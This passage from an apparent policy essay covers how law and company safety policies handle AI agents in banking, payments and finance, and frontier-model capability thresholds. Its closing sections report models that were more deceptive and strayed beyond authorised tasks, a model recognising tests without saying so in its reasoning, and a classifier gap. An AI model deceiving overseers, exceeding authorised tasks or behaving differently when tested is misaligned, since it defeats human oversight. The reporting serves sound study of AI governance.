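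Others addressed the risk in their contracts. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) announced terms that took effect on November 24. Under these terms, requests that come through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you", and the bank may block particular tools. *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes more of the new section. The bank treats an agent's transactions as authorised by the customer "without further verification", even if somebody has manipulated the agent's inputs. Customers who withdraw an agent's permission must keep evidence that they did so. The section's definition of an AI agent includes software with no autonomy, so it might cover a script that pays the same bill every month. Citi added a caution about outside agents to its user agreement in the same month, according to PYMNTS's *Citi Cautions Customers Against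 Using Third-Party AI Agents* (2026).

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits what these terms can do. It doesn't let consumers sign away its protections, and it makes the bank prove that a disputed transfer was authorised. As Faisal points out, the liability terms themselves apply only "subject to applicable law or regulation". If Ana's $900 transfer was unauthorised under Regulation E, the contract can't make it authorised. The bakery doesn't have these protections and might be bound by all the terms.

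The banks have good reasons to worry. One executive told Mills that the bank struggled to tell agents apart, or to tell whether a customer had sent them. Bank of America wants a human to approve money leaving an account, and fears that customers won't be able to trace what an agent has moved. But the banks also have money at stake. Albu reports that lenders have told regulators that agents could shift idle deposits into products that pay more. If an agent moved $10,000 from an account paying 0.1% to one paying 3.5%, its owner would gain $340 a year and the bank would lose a cheap source of funds. Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, observes that several big banks tightened their terms while building their own AI assistants.

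Blocking agents applies a category-based rule to a problem of authorisation. The bank wants to know whether the customer agreed to a payment, but it checks whether a human is typing. This stops an agent from paying the electricity bill exactly as its owner asked, but it doesn't stop a human caller from talking a pensioner into emptying a savings account. It also gives developers the same reason to disguise their agents that Perplexity had in Amazon's store. Letting software read balances but not make payments is a better rule, because it depends partly on what the agent does.

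Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), in the version in force from May, already made customers responsible for everything an appointed human delegate did, including transactions "you did not want or intend", so holding them responsible for AI agents is much less of a departure than it may seem. But a delegate got a separate username and password, and the bank could offer tools to limit what that delegate could see or do, whereas a customer who shares a password with an agent gives it access to the whole account. If banks likewise gave agents their own logins, with a spending limit, they would have a much better case for holding customers responsible for whatever the agents did within that limit.

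At a banking conference in November, an enforcement attorney from New York said that AI providers, rather than banks or customers, should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS. That would put the cost on the company best placed to fix the agent, although it works less well where the instructions were vague. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect the question to reach the courts. By early December, California was looking into whether big banks were unfairly shifting losses onto customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

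### Authentication that expects a human

European law doesn't ban agents from making payments, but it assumes that a person is there to approve them. The second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) requires "strong customer authentication" for most payments customers make online. The bank must check at least two of three things: something only the customer knows, such as a password; something only the customer has, such as a phone; and something the customer is, such as a fingerprint. Britain kept much the same rules after leaving the EU.

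An agent could pass some of these checks. It can store a password and hold a cryptographic key that does the job of a phone. It has no fingerprint, but two elements are enough. However, a password the agent also knows is no longer something only the customer knows. Customers also have a legal duty to keep their security details safe, so a customer who shares them may later be denied a refund.

A further requirement, called dynamic linking, causes more difficulty. For an online payment, the bank must tell the payer the amount and the recipient, and tie the approval code to both. If either changes, the code stops working. This protects well against a criminal who alters a payment on its way to the bank, but it also means the bakery's owner can't approve next month's flour purchase today, because nobody yet knows which mill will sell the flour or at what price.

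The exemptions help only a little. A bank may skip the check for online payments of up to €30 until the customer has either spent €100 or made five such payments since the last check, depending on which limit the bank uses. An agent buying yeast at €25 a time could place four or five orders before a human had to complete a check. Regular payments of the same amount to the same recipient need the check only once, and a bank may skip it for recipients the customer has listed as trusted. Charges that a seller initiates, such as a subscription, generally fall outside the rule once the customer has approved the arrangement. These provisions suit an agent that pays a known supplier but are of little use to one looking for a new supplier.

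Banks have reason to be careful with exemptions from strong authentication. Under PSD2, a customer whose bank didn't require it bears no loss from an unauthorised payment unless the customer acted fraudulently. UK Finance says the British version of these rules limits how many purchases an agent can make for a customer. It wants the rules to keep requiring strong evidence of what the customer intended, but to be less specific about how a bank gets it. The association represents firms that would profit from agents' payments, but its proposal fits the purpose of the check, which is to establish that the customer wanted this payment, and a fingerprint is only one way of showing that.

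### What a signed mandate can prove

A bank can see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper allowed. Payment mandates are meant to provide that information. Google published one design, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. It uses cryptographic signatures, which show whether a message has changed since someone signed it. Similar signatures can identify an agent to a website.

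Suppose the bakery's owner asks an agent for a dough mixer under $500 and is at hand to approve the purchase. In the original version of AP2, this works roughly as follows:

1. The agent finds a mixer for $450. The shop draws up a cart showing the item, the price and the terms of sale, and signs it. The shop has now committed itself to that offer.
2. The agent has the cart displayed on the owner's phone. The owner unlocks the phone with a fingerprint or a PIN, and the phone signs the cart with a key stored in its hardware. This signed record is the cart mandate.
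3. A shorter record, the payment mandate, goes to the card network and the bank with the request for payment. It shows that an agent took part and whether the owner was present.
4. The shop checks that the owner signed the same cart it offered. The bank uses the payment mandate, along with its usual fraud checks, to decide whether to pay.

If the agent had swapped the mixer for a more expensive one after the owner approved the purchase, the signatures would no longer match. The owner couldn't easily deny having seen the price. This arrangement fits dynamic linking well, because the owner approves a specific amount and shop.

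When the owner won't be present for a purchase, AP2 uses an intent mandate, which the owner signs in advance. The mandate can set a price limit, name acceptable products or sellers, require refundable goods and give an expiry date. It also includes the agent's restatement of the request in ordinary language, so the owner can spot a misunderstanding before signing. The agent may then buy without asking again, although a seller that isn't sure the order matches the mandate can require the owner to confirm it.

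Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol mainly concerns who the agent is. The agent signs its messages to a shop's website, so the shop can check that Visa has approved the agent and whether it is there to browse or to buy. Mastercard's Agent Pay replaces the card number with a token that works only for a registered agent and within limits the customer has agreed to, so a copied token would be far less useful to a thief than a copied card number. Both schemes overlap with the know-your-agent checks that banks are considering, and neither by itself proves that the customer wanted a particular item.

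A vague instruction such as "cheaper" is still hard to check under a mandate. A mixer that is cheap because it is too small for a bakery can satisfy every signed condition and still not be what the owner meant. A signature shows that somebody unlocked the owner's phone, not that the owner read the screen, and people who approve twenty carts a day will probably stop reading them. A seller also can't always tell whether the agent is within its budget. If the owner allows $2,000 a month and the mill bills $1,500, the mill can see that the bill is below the limit, but not that the agent spent $1,200 elsewhere the week before. The bank that holds the account could detect the overspending if it knew the limit.

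AP2 was designed first for card purchases, but the same idea can be applied to the fraudulent invoice. If the owner had signed a mandate to "pay invoices under £1,000", the payment to the fraudster would satisfy it. The mandate would make things worse for the owner, because the bank would hold signed proof of very broad consent. If the mandate had instead listed the approved suppliers with their account numbers, the bank could have compared the new account with the list and refused to pay. However, the owner would have to approve each new supplier, including the cheaper flour mill that the agent was supposed to find.

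## Rules that attach to an activity

A signed mandate can show what the bakery's owner allowed the agent to do, but the company running the agent may still need a licence to offer the service. In Britain, the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 forbids carrying on a "regulated activity", such as advising on investments or arranging mortgages, without authorisation or an exemption. Separate regulations treat payment services in much the same way. Breaking the Act's ban is a crime with a maximum sentence of two years in prison, and the offender usually can't enforce the resulting agreements against customers.

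An activity triggers these rules, but they apply to a "person", so a regulator has to establish both that the activity took place and who carried it on.

### Agents that do more than inform

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) enforces the British ban. Its *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on November 24, covers banks, technology providers and social media platforms. *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) reports that calling a business a technology provider does not remove the need for authorisation. Once an agent moves money, arranges borrowing or makes investment decisions, the company behind it must work out which of these activities need authorisation. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the FCA wants companies to look at what their agents actually do. Payment services, financial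 promotions, credit broking and financial advice may need authorisation.

Suppose a software company sells an agent that explains savings accounts to British households. An update lets the agent pass loan applications to lenders, which may make the company a credit broker. Another lets it transfer money between a customer's accounts, which may make the company subject to payment rules. The company may still think of itself as a software business. The FCA expects some products to come to need authorisation in this way. Regulators don't have to amend the rules when software gains a new ability, but the company has to check again which rules apply after every significant update.

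A general-purpose agent with a web browser may be able to use a bank's website even though its developer never built a banking feature. The developer could argue that the customer is making the payment with a tool, much as the Ninth Circuit held that Perplexity's customers were the ones visiting Amazon's store. A British regulator wouldn't have to accept an argument based on American hacking law, and the argument would be weaker if the developer advertised the agent as a way to manage money.

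### Where information becomes advice

Agents that only talk are harder to classify. The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, an outgoing official, to study how AI could change financial services for consumers. In *The Mills Review*, Mills (2026) calls the boundary of what the FCA regulates the "perimeter". A company falls within it if it carries out a listed activity involving a listed product "by way of business", meaning continuously and for commercial purposes. Mills considers this approach broadly sound because it works the same way for a bank, an insurer, a technology firm "or even a dentist".

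The regulatory perimeter separates advice from guidance. Explaining to a customer how pensions work is guidance. Telling her to move her pension into a particular fund because of her age and salary is a personal recommendation, which needs authorisation. A chatbot can move from guidance to advice within one conversation as the customer reveals more about herself. About 9% of British consumers use traditional financial advice, while around 26% trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, often without realising that the formal routes to compensation won't apply.

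Authorised firms told Mills that they can't compete with chatbots on equal terms. Unless they give full advice, they can offer only "targeted support", meaning suggestions designed for groups of similar customers, while a chatbot can tailor its answer to one person. Mills also worries that a chatbot company could attract users with free information and later take commission for referring them to lenders, or charge financial firms for a prominent place in its answers. The company would gradually become more like a broker, with no obvious point at which it should have applied for a licence.

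The FCA's published position is that people who use general-purpose models aren't receiving regulated advice. Fatchett disputes this in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* The objection is strongest where a chatbot reads someone's bank statements and then names a fund to buy, since a human who regularly did that for a fee would need authorisation. The chatbot company's best reply is probably that it sells a general service and so doesn't give investment advice "by way of business". But that reply depends on what kind of company it is, which a function-based rule is supposed to ignore. The reply would also be hard to maintain if the fund paid the company commission.

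This supports a common objection to function-based rules, that activities are hard to define at the edges. Categories have the same problem, as with Hart's bicycle, and some of the doubt about activities goes away when agents act, because it's usually clear whether money has moved. But Mills expects autonomous agents to fit the definition of advice even less well than chatbots do. An agent that moves savings to the best account every night never recommends anything for the customer to accept or reject. Other activities on the list, such as providing payment services, may cover it, but lawmakers will have to keep checking the list for gaps.

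The government and Parliament decide which activities fall inside the regulatory perimeter, as the FCA explains in its perimeter report. Under the Designated Activities Regime, the Treasury can regulate a specific activity without requiring everyone who does it to become an authorised firm. This approach might suit chatbots that compare mortgages, for example.

In July 2026 Mills recommended that the FCA review general-purpose models outside its regulatory perimeter within three to six months. The FCA had not responded by September 8 (Figueiredo, 2026, *AI tests UK financial regulations' scope along with firms' cyber defenses*). The FCA's November statement explains how companies should apply the existing perimeter to agents.

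### Limits on every order

Function-based rules were tested earlier in American stock markets, where software was placing orders long before AI agents existed. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in 2010. The rule (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) requires a broker with access to an exchange to have controls that reject orders above preset credit or capital limits, orders whose price or size looks like a mistake, and apparent duplicates.

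The rule treats orders from people and programs the same way. If a customer with a $1 million limit has already used $900,000, the broker's system should reject an order for another $200,000, whether a person or an AI agent sent it. The broker must keep these financial controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so it can't rely on a customer's agent to enforce the limit. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

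Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, broke this rule in 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the accident to a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. In July 2012 a technician copied new code to seven of the program's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still contained Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a signal that had once switched Power Peg on, so orders carrying that signal started the old function when they reached the eighth server on August 1.

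Power Peg was supposed to stop once it had traded enough shares to fill a customer's order. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted those shares and never retested the rest, so the server kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. While looking for the cause, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly, and those servers began sending excess orders too. Knight lost over $460 million.

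The market access rule had applied since July 2011, and Knight's staff had concluded that the firm complied. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but no automatic control stopped new orders once the account passed it. Staff had to watch a screen that didn't display the limits. Before the market opened, an internal system had also sent staff 97 emails about a Power Peg error, but nobody acted on them. The SEC thought a second technician checking the installation could have prevented the episode.

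In its first enforcement action under the rule, the SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay a $12 million penalty. That was less than 3% of what the accident had already cost, so the penalty can't have given Knight much more reason to be careful. The rule could have helped by making the firm install particular safeguards in advance, but it failed to do so. It did make the SEC's case straightforward, because the offence was having inadequate controls and the SEC didn't have to show that anyone at Knight meant to place the orders. It is hard to tell how many similar accidents the rule has prevented, because orders that a broker's controls reject rarely make the news.

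The rule could apply to AI agents as written, but it sets limits only for each customer and each broker. If 1,000 customers' agents each sold $50,000 of the same share in the same minute, they would sell $50 million in total without any customer coming near a $1 million limit. If the customers used many brokers, no broker would see the total. As a separate safeguard against this, US exchanges pause trading in a share when its price moves too far too quickly, regardless of who is selling.

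### Tornado Cash under two laws

Knight was easy to find and could pay its penalty. But a rule triggered by an activity still needs someone to obey it, which is a serious objection to such rules when nobody seems to be running the software. Tornado Cash, a program that hides where cryptocurrency came from, raised this problem under two laws.

A user pays a fixed amount, such as 1 ether, into a shared pool and keeps a secret code. Later, the user can withdraw the money to a new wallet by proving cryptographically that they made one of the deposits, without revealing which one. Deposits and withdrawals are public but hard to match. The pools are smart contracts, and in 2020 the developers gave up their power to change or delete them.

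The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, alleging that Tornado Cash laundered money for criminals, including North Korean hackers. OFAC relied on a law that lets the government block property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Six people sued, and the trial court sided with OFAC, according to BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*. The court held that Tornado Cash was an entity that OFAC could sanction, that the smart contracts were property, and that the organisation behind them had an interest in them because it earned revenue from them.

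In *Van Loon v. TREA* (2024), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reversed that decision. It held that the unchangeable contracts weren't property because nobody could own them or stop others from using them, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code* (2024). OFAC's definition of property includes contracts and services, but the court found that the code was neither, even though programmers call it a "smart contract", according to BakerHostetler's *Victory for Tornado Cash as Court Rules Sanctions Were Unlawful* (2024). The judges saw the code as more like a tool that people use to perform a service.

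The ruling doesn't protect software that someone can still change. Some legislation requires organisations that run on smart contracts to keep the contracts upgradeable, and Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* warns that this may let OFAC sanction them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions on Tornado Cash in March 2025, and the trial court barred it from enforcing them the following month.

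Money-transmission law classifies a business by what it does. FinCEN's May 2019 guidance on cryptocurrency applies a general test, under which a money transmitter accepts money, or something that substitutes for it, from one person and sends it to another person or place by any means. For companies that provide crypto wallets, the guidance uses four criteria: who owns the money, where it is stored, whether the owner deals directly with the payment network, and whether the company has total independent control over the money. A company that holds its customers' keys and sends coins for them is generally a money transmitter, while one that only supplies software to customers who keep their own keys generally isn't.

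The guidance makes the same distinction for mixing. Someone who accepts coins and passes them on in a way that hides their source is a money transmitter, but someone who only supplies mixing software is not. The guidance compares programs that run on a blockchain to cryptocurrency cash machines. If such a program accepts and transmits value, the definition of a money transmitter can apply to the program, its owners or operators, or both. Applying it to the program alone achieves very little, because a program can't register with FinCEN or pay a fine. FinCEN's regulations also define a money transmitter as a "person".

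In 2023, prosecutors charged Roman Storm, one of Tornado Cash's founders, partly under a criminal statute on unlicensed money transmitting businesses. Storm's lawyers argued that he had never controlled users' money, but the trial judge ruled in 2024 that the statute didn't require control. Prosecutors later dropped the claim that the business had failed to register and relied on the claim that Storm knew the business was moving criminals' money. They pointed to the founders' work around the unchangeable code, such as running a website that made the pools easy to use.

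In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to operate the business. The jury couldn't agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions, so prosecutors could retry him on those. Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction. Later in August, a senior Justice Department official said the department would not approve new charges of this kind where software is truly decentralised and the defendant has no control over users' assets.

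The sanctions case failed because nobody owned the code, while the prosecution could go ahead because a person had helped run a business around it. If a founder published a similar program, earned nothing from it and walked away, money-transmission law might not apply to anyone either. Most AI agents differ from Tornado Cash because someone pays for the servers and can update the software or switch it off. Even an agent with its own crypto wallet usually depends on a company that rents it computing power.

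### Intended uses in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets its scope by category but attaches most of its heavier duties to particular uses. It defines an AI system, roughly, as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can affect its surroundings. This covers a spam filter as well as the bakery's agent. The Act bans a few uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and classes others as high-risk, including sorting job applications and assessing people's creditworthiness. Separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models depend on what a model can do.

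Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. Businesses that deploy these systems must assign competent people to oversee them. For the uses listed in the Act, these duties have been postponed until December 2027.

Because the Act starts with a category, the same activity can fall inside or outside it. A spreadsheet that rejects every applicant with less than two years' experience isn't an AI system if it only follows rules that people wrote. An AI system that learned to reject the same applicants would be covered, although the effect on them is identical. This distinction makes some sense, because a manager can read the spreadsheet's rule but may find it hard to discover a model's reasons.

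General-purpose agents put more strain on the Act's rules on use. These rules classify a system largely by its "intended purpose", which the developer sets out in instructions and sales material before anyone uses the product. The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reported that the Act had already created uncertainty about how regulators would treat agents in finance.

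Suppose a bakery in Lyon subscribes to an agent that its developer sells for "everyday office tasks". The owner tells it to find another baker. The agent places an advertisement, receives 80 applications, ranks them and shows the owner the top five. Sorting job applications is on the Act's high-risk list, but the developer didn't sell the agent as a recruitment tool, and the owner may not have known that it would rank anyone. The Act exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if the system profiles people, and ranking applicants usually involves profiling them.

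Under the Act, a business that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the developer's duties. That is reasonable for a company that turns a chatbot into a recruitment product, but a bakery with six employees that uses an agent to rank job applicants can't write technical documentation for a model it has never examined. The bakery could argue that it didn't change the purpose, since hiring is an everyday office task. If that is right, the developer may have been selling a high-risk system without meeting the requirements. Developers can avoid this problem by excluding recruitment in the instructions, but that won't protect applicants if the agent ranks them anyway.

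A developer could instead make the agent stop whenever a task involves a high-risk use and ask the owner to confirm that the right safeguards are in place. The agent would have to recognise the use, which is easy when it opens a folder of job applications. It is harder when the owner asks which of this week's emails deserve a reply and some are from bakers looking for work.

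## Safety policies triggered by what a model can do

A developer can test the model behind a general-purpose agent before anyone uses it, even though it can't foresee every job that customers will give the agent. The largest AI companies have written safety policies based on such tests. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies had followed by early 2026.

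### From a dangerous ability to a safeguard

Under these policies, a company names an ability that could lead to disaster, sets a capability threshold, tests its models, and adds safeguards when a model reaches the threshold. For example, one threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers AI systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The safeguards include classifiers, which are programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones, and security controls to stop thieves from copying the model.

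The safeguards depend partly on who the user is, because trusted users can get exemptions from the classifiers.

A company can also act before it knows a model is dangerous. In May 2025, Anthropic switched on these safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. This matters because tests increasingly give unclear results.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

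The most closely watched threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns AI that speeds up AI research, since faster research could bring every other dangerous ability sooner. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 of the policy as current on December 2, 2026.

There are two ways to meet the threshold. One is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which the policy takes to mean within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has three conditions:

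- Anthropic observes or expects AI abilities overall to improve at twice the normal rate.
- It is plausible that automated research or engineering explains a substantial part of the increase, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

The new rate of progress must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. In the policy's example, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling that rate means two years' progress in one, or a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. Doubling researchers' productivity might produce a much smaller gain, because doubling what goes into research doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

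Anthropic settled a difficult case in a July 2026 revision. Suppose progress would have slowed to a threefold gain per year without AI, but AI keeps it at ninefold. AI has doubled the rate, since a ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains, but the threshold isn't met because overall progress is no faster than before. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might continue instead of accelerating. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

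Anthropic's policy lists the company's own plans for this threshold separately from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of how its models behave, and public reports that outsiders review. The industry recommendations are stricter. Under them, a developer should make a strong argument that not even the developer's own chief executive, or thieves backed by a powerful state, could use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own.

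In August 2026 Anthropic reported that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw an unredacted version of the report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models hadn't crossed the threshold.

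On November 9, Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day, in a filing for its stock market listing, the company said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models". Both statements can be true because the second route to the threshold measures the pace of progress rather than any single model's ability. Zinner points out that counting expectations makes sense because test results arrive after the research that produced them.

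However, outsiders can't easily check an expectation. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative and said that publishing it could help other developers move faster. The policy requires outside review of a risk report if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model that crosses this threshold. It isn't obvious how this requirement applies when the company has met the threshold but says its newest model hasn't. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, can also request an outside review of any risk report, but that review doesn't have to be public.

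### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind do it

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches Critical needs such safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. A model reaches Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

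The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "critical capability levels". The company also sets lower alert thresholds, meant to give it time to prepare before a model reaches a critical level. In 2025, its Gemini 2.5 Pro model reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level.

The three companies disagree about which abilities belong in such a policy. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company moved persuasion out of its framework in April 2025 and now handles it through other policies. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own policy five months later. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic removed references to cyber operations when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Six months later, OpenAI halted some of its own work, partly because of its cybersecurity threshold.

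### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic's February rewrite also dropped what the company had called a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. That commitment implied that it would pause if necessary. Anthropic now argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace of development. It still promises to delay if it has a clear lead over its competitors in developing a model that crosses the research threshold, or if all the competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk and Anthropic has not yet matched them.

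Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund point to a footnote that let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also notes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Critics reply that the company benefited from people believing the promise, a concern that *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* examines.

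A reasonable argument for the change is that if reaching a threshold means an expensive pause, a company has a strong incentive to decide that it hasn't reached it. Anthropic declared in November that it had met its research threshold, which may have been easier because the policy mostly called for plans and reports. But a threshold that a company can cross without stopping protects the public less. Williams and Freund accept the case for honesty about what the company will really do, but warn that Anthropic still largely evaluates itself.

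OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already made their policies partly conditional on what other developers do. In February 2025, Google DeepMind revised its framework to say that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Since April 2025, OpenAI has said it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

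### What the companies did in 2026

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. The company said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave more detail eleven days later. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company attributed the slowdown partly to Astra and partly to a separate security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so the threshold can't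 account for all of the slowdown. The new safeguards required substantial computing power, with monitoring using about a fifth as much as the work it monitored.

In September OpenAI shelved a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of how it behaved. The company had planned to release it in October, but the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer and users intend. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

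A capability threshold concerns what a model could do, whereas OpenAI's September decision was about what the model tended to do. Agents need both kinds of test. A very capable model might be safe enough if it reliably followed its instructions, while a less capable one that ignored spending limits could still empty the bakery's account.

A policy with a sensible threshold and the right safeguard can still leave people unprotected if the safeguard fails after the company adopts it. Anthropic disclosed in August that its classifiers for chemical and biological risks had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

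On November 30, Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Since April, Anthropic's policy had explicitly allowed pauses even when it didn't require them.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz predicts that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find a way around it. He also expects companies to act on an obviously dangerous model even if it hasn't technically crossed a threshold. Events in 2026 only partly fit the prediction. Anthropic revised its research threshold in July, but it declared the revised threshold met four months later, although it could have kept arguing that the evidence was unclear.

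### What tests can miss

A test can easily understate what a model can do, because the result depends on how hard the testers try. Suppose a model completes a step in a cyberattack on 20% of attempts. A tester who runs it once will probably see it fail, but an attacker who tries ten times has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. In 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its tests had omitted basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or prompting the model to reason step by step.

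A model may also refuse to help make a weapon even though it could, so developers test "helpful-only" versions, which they haven't trained to refuse. These tests can still be inconclusive. When Anthropic tested a helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5.1 on running an influence campaign, the score fell in the range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test used simulated people and seemed too easy to measure higher levels of ability.

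Models can also recognise that they are being tested. The system card for Claude Mythos 5, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, reports that the model recognised tests at significant rates and didn't always mention this in its written reasoning. A model that behaves differently under test could look safer or less capable than it is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its analysis that models may be better at acting covertly, or more aware of tests, than the company believes.

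Agents add a further difficulty because their abilities depend on their tools. A model that can only describe how to break into a server may be able to do it once it has a web browser, a program for running code and permission to keep trying overnight. The developer may test the model with one set of tools, and the firm that builds an agent on it may later add others, so the developer's test results don't establish what the agent can do.

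In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had reached its research threshold, and that doing so required more subjective judgements than it would like. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's risk report from that month did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. A company can respond to weak tests by adding safeguards whenever it can't rule out a dangerous ability, as OpenAI did with Astra. A law is harder to write that way, because a company facing a fine needs to know in advance whether the law applies to it.

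### Training compute in the law

Legislators have therefore relied on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can estimate it before training begins, and it stays the same even if the model deliberately does badly on a test.

Alongside its duties for particular uses, the EU's AI Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks and reduce them, protect it from theft, and report serious incidents. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold. The Commission must consider, among other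 factors, which tools the model can access, which could be important for agents.

The definition and the presumption can diverge over time because the definition becomes more demanding as the best models improve, while the 10²⁵ figure stays the same until the Commission changes it. The definition also compares a model with its competitors rather than with a fixed level of danger, even though a model that can help someone make a weapon is no safer after a better model comes out.

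California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, assigns duties based on training compute and company revenue. A "frontier developer" is one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. If it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they set and assess capability thresholds, and they face penalties of up to $1 million per violation if they don't follow it.

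So the law uses compute and revenue to determine which companies it covers, and those companies then write the capability-based rules themselves. This gives some voluntary promises legal force, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic has a separate document for its legal obligations, and OpenAI (2026) published one in May that applies relevant parts of its Preparedness Framework to the requirements in California and the EU. The commitments a regulator can enforce may therefore differ from those in the better-known policy.

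New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for advanced models. After negotiations with the governor, lawmakers amended it to resemble California's law and adopted the same $500 million revenue test. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days.

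### Why compute is becoming a worse proxy

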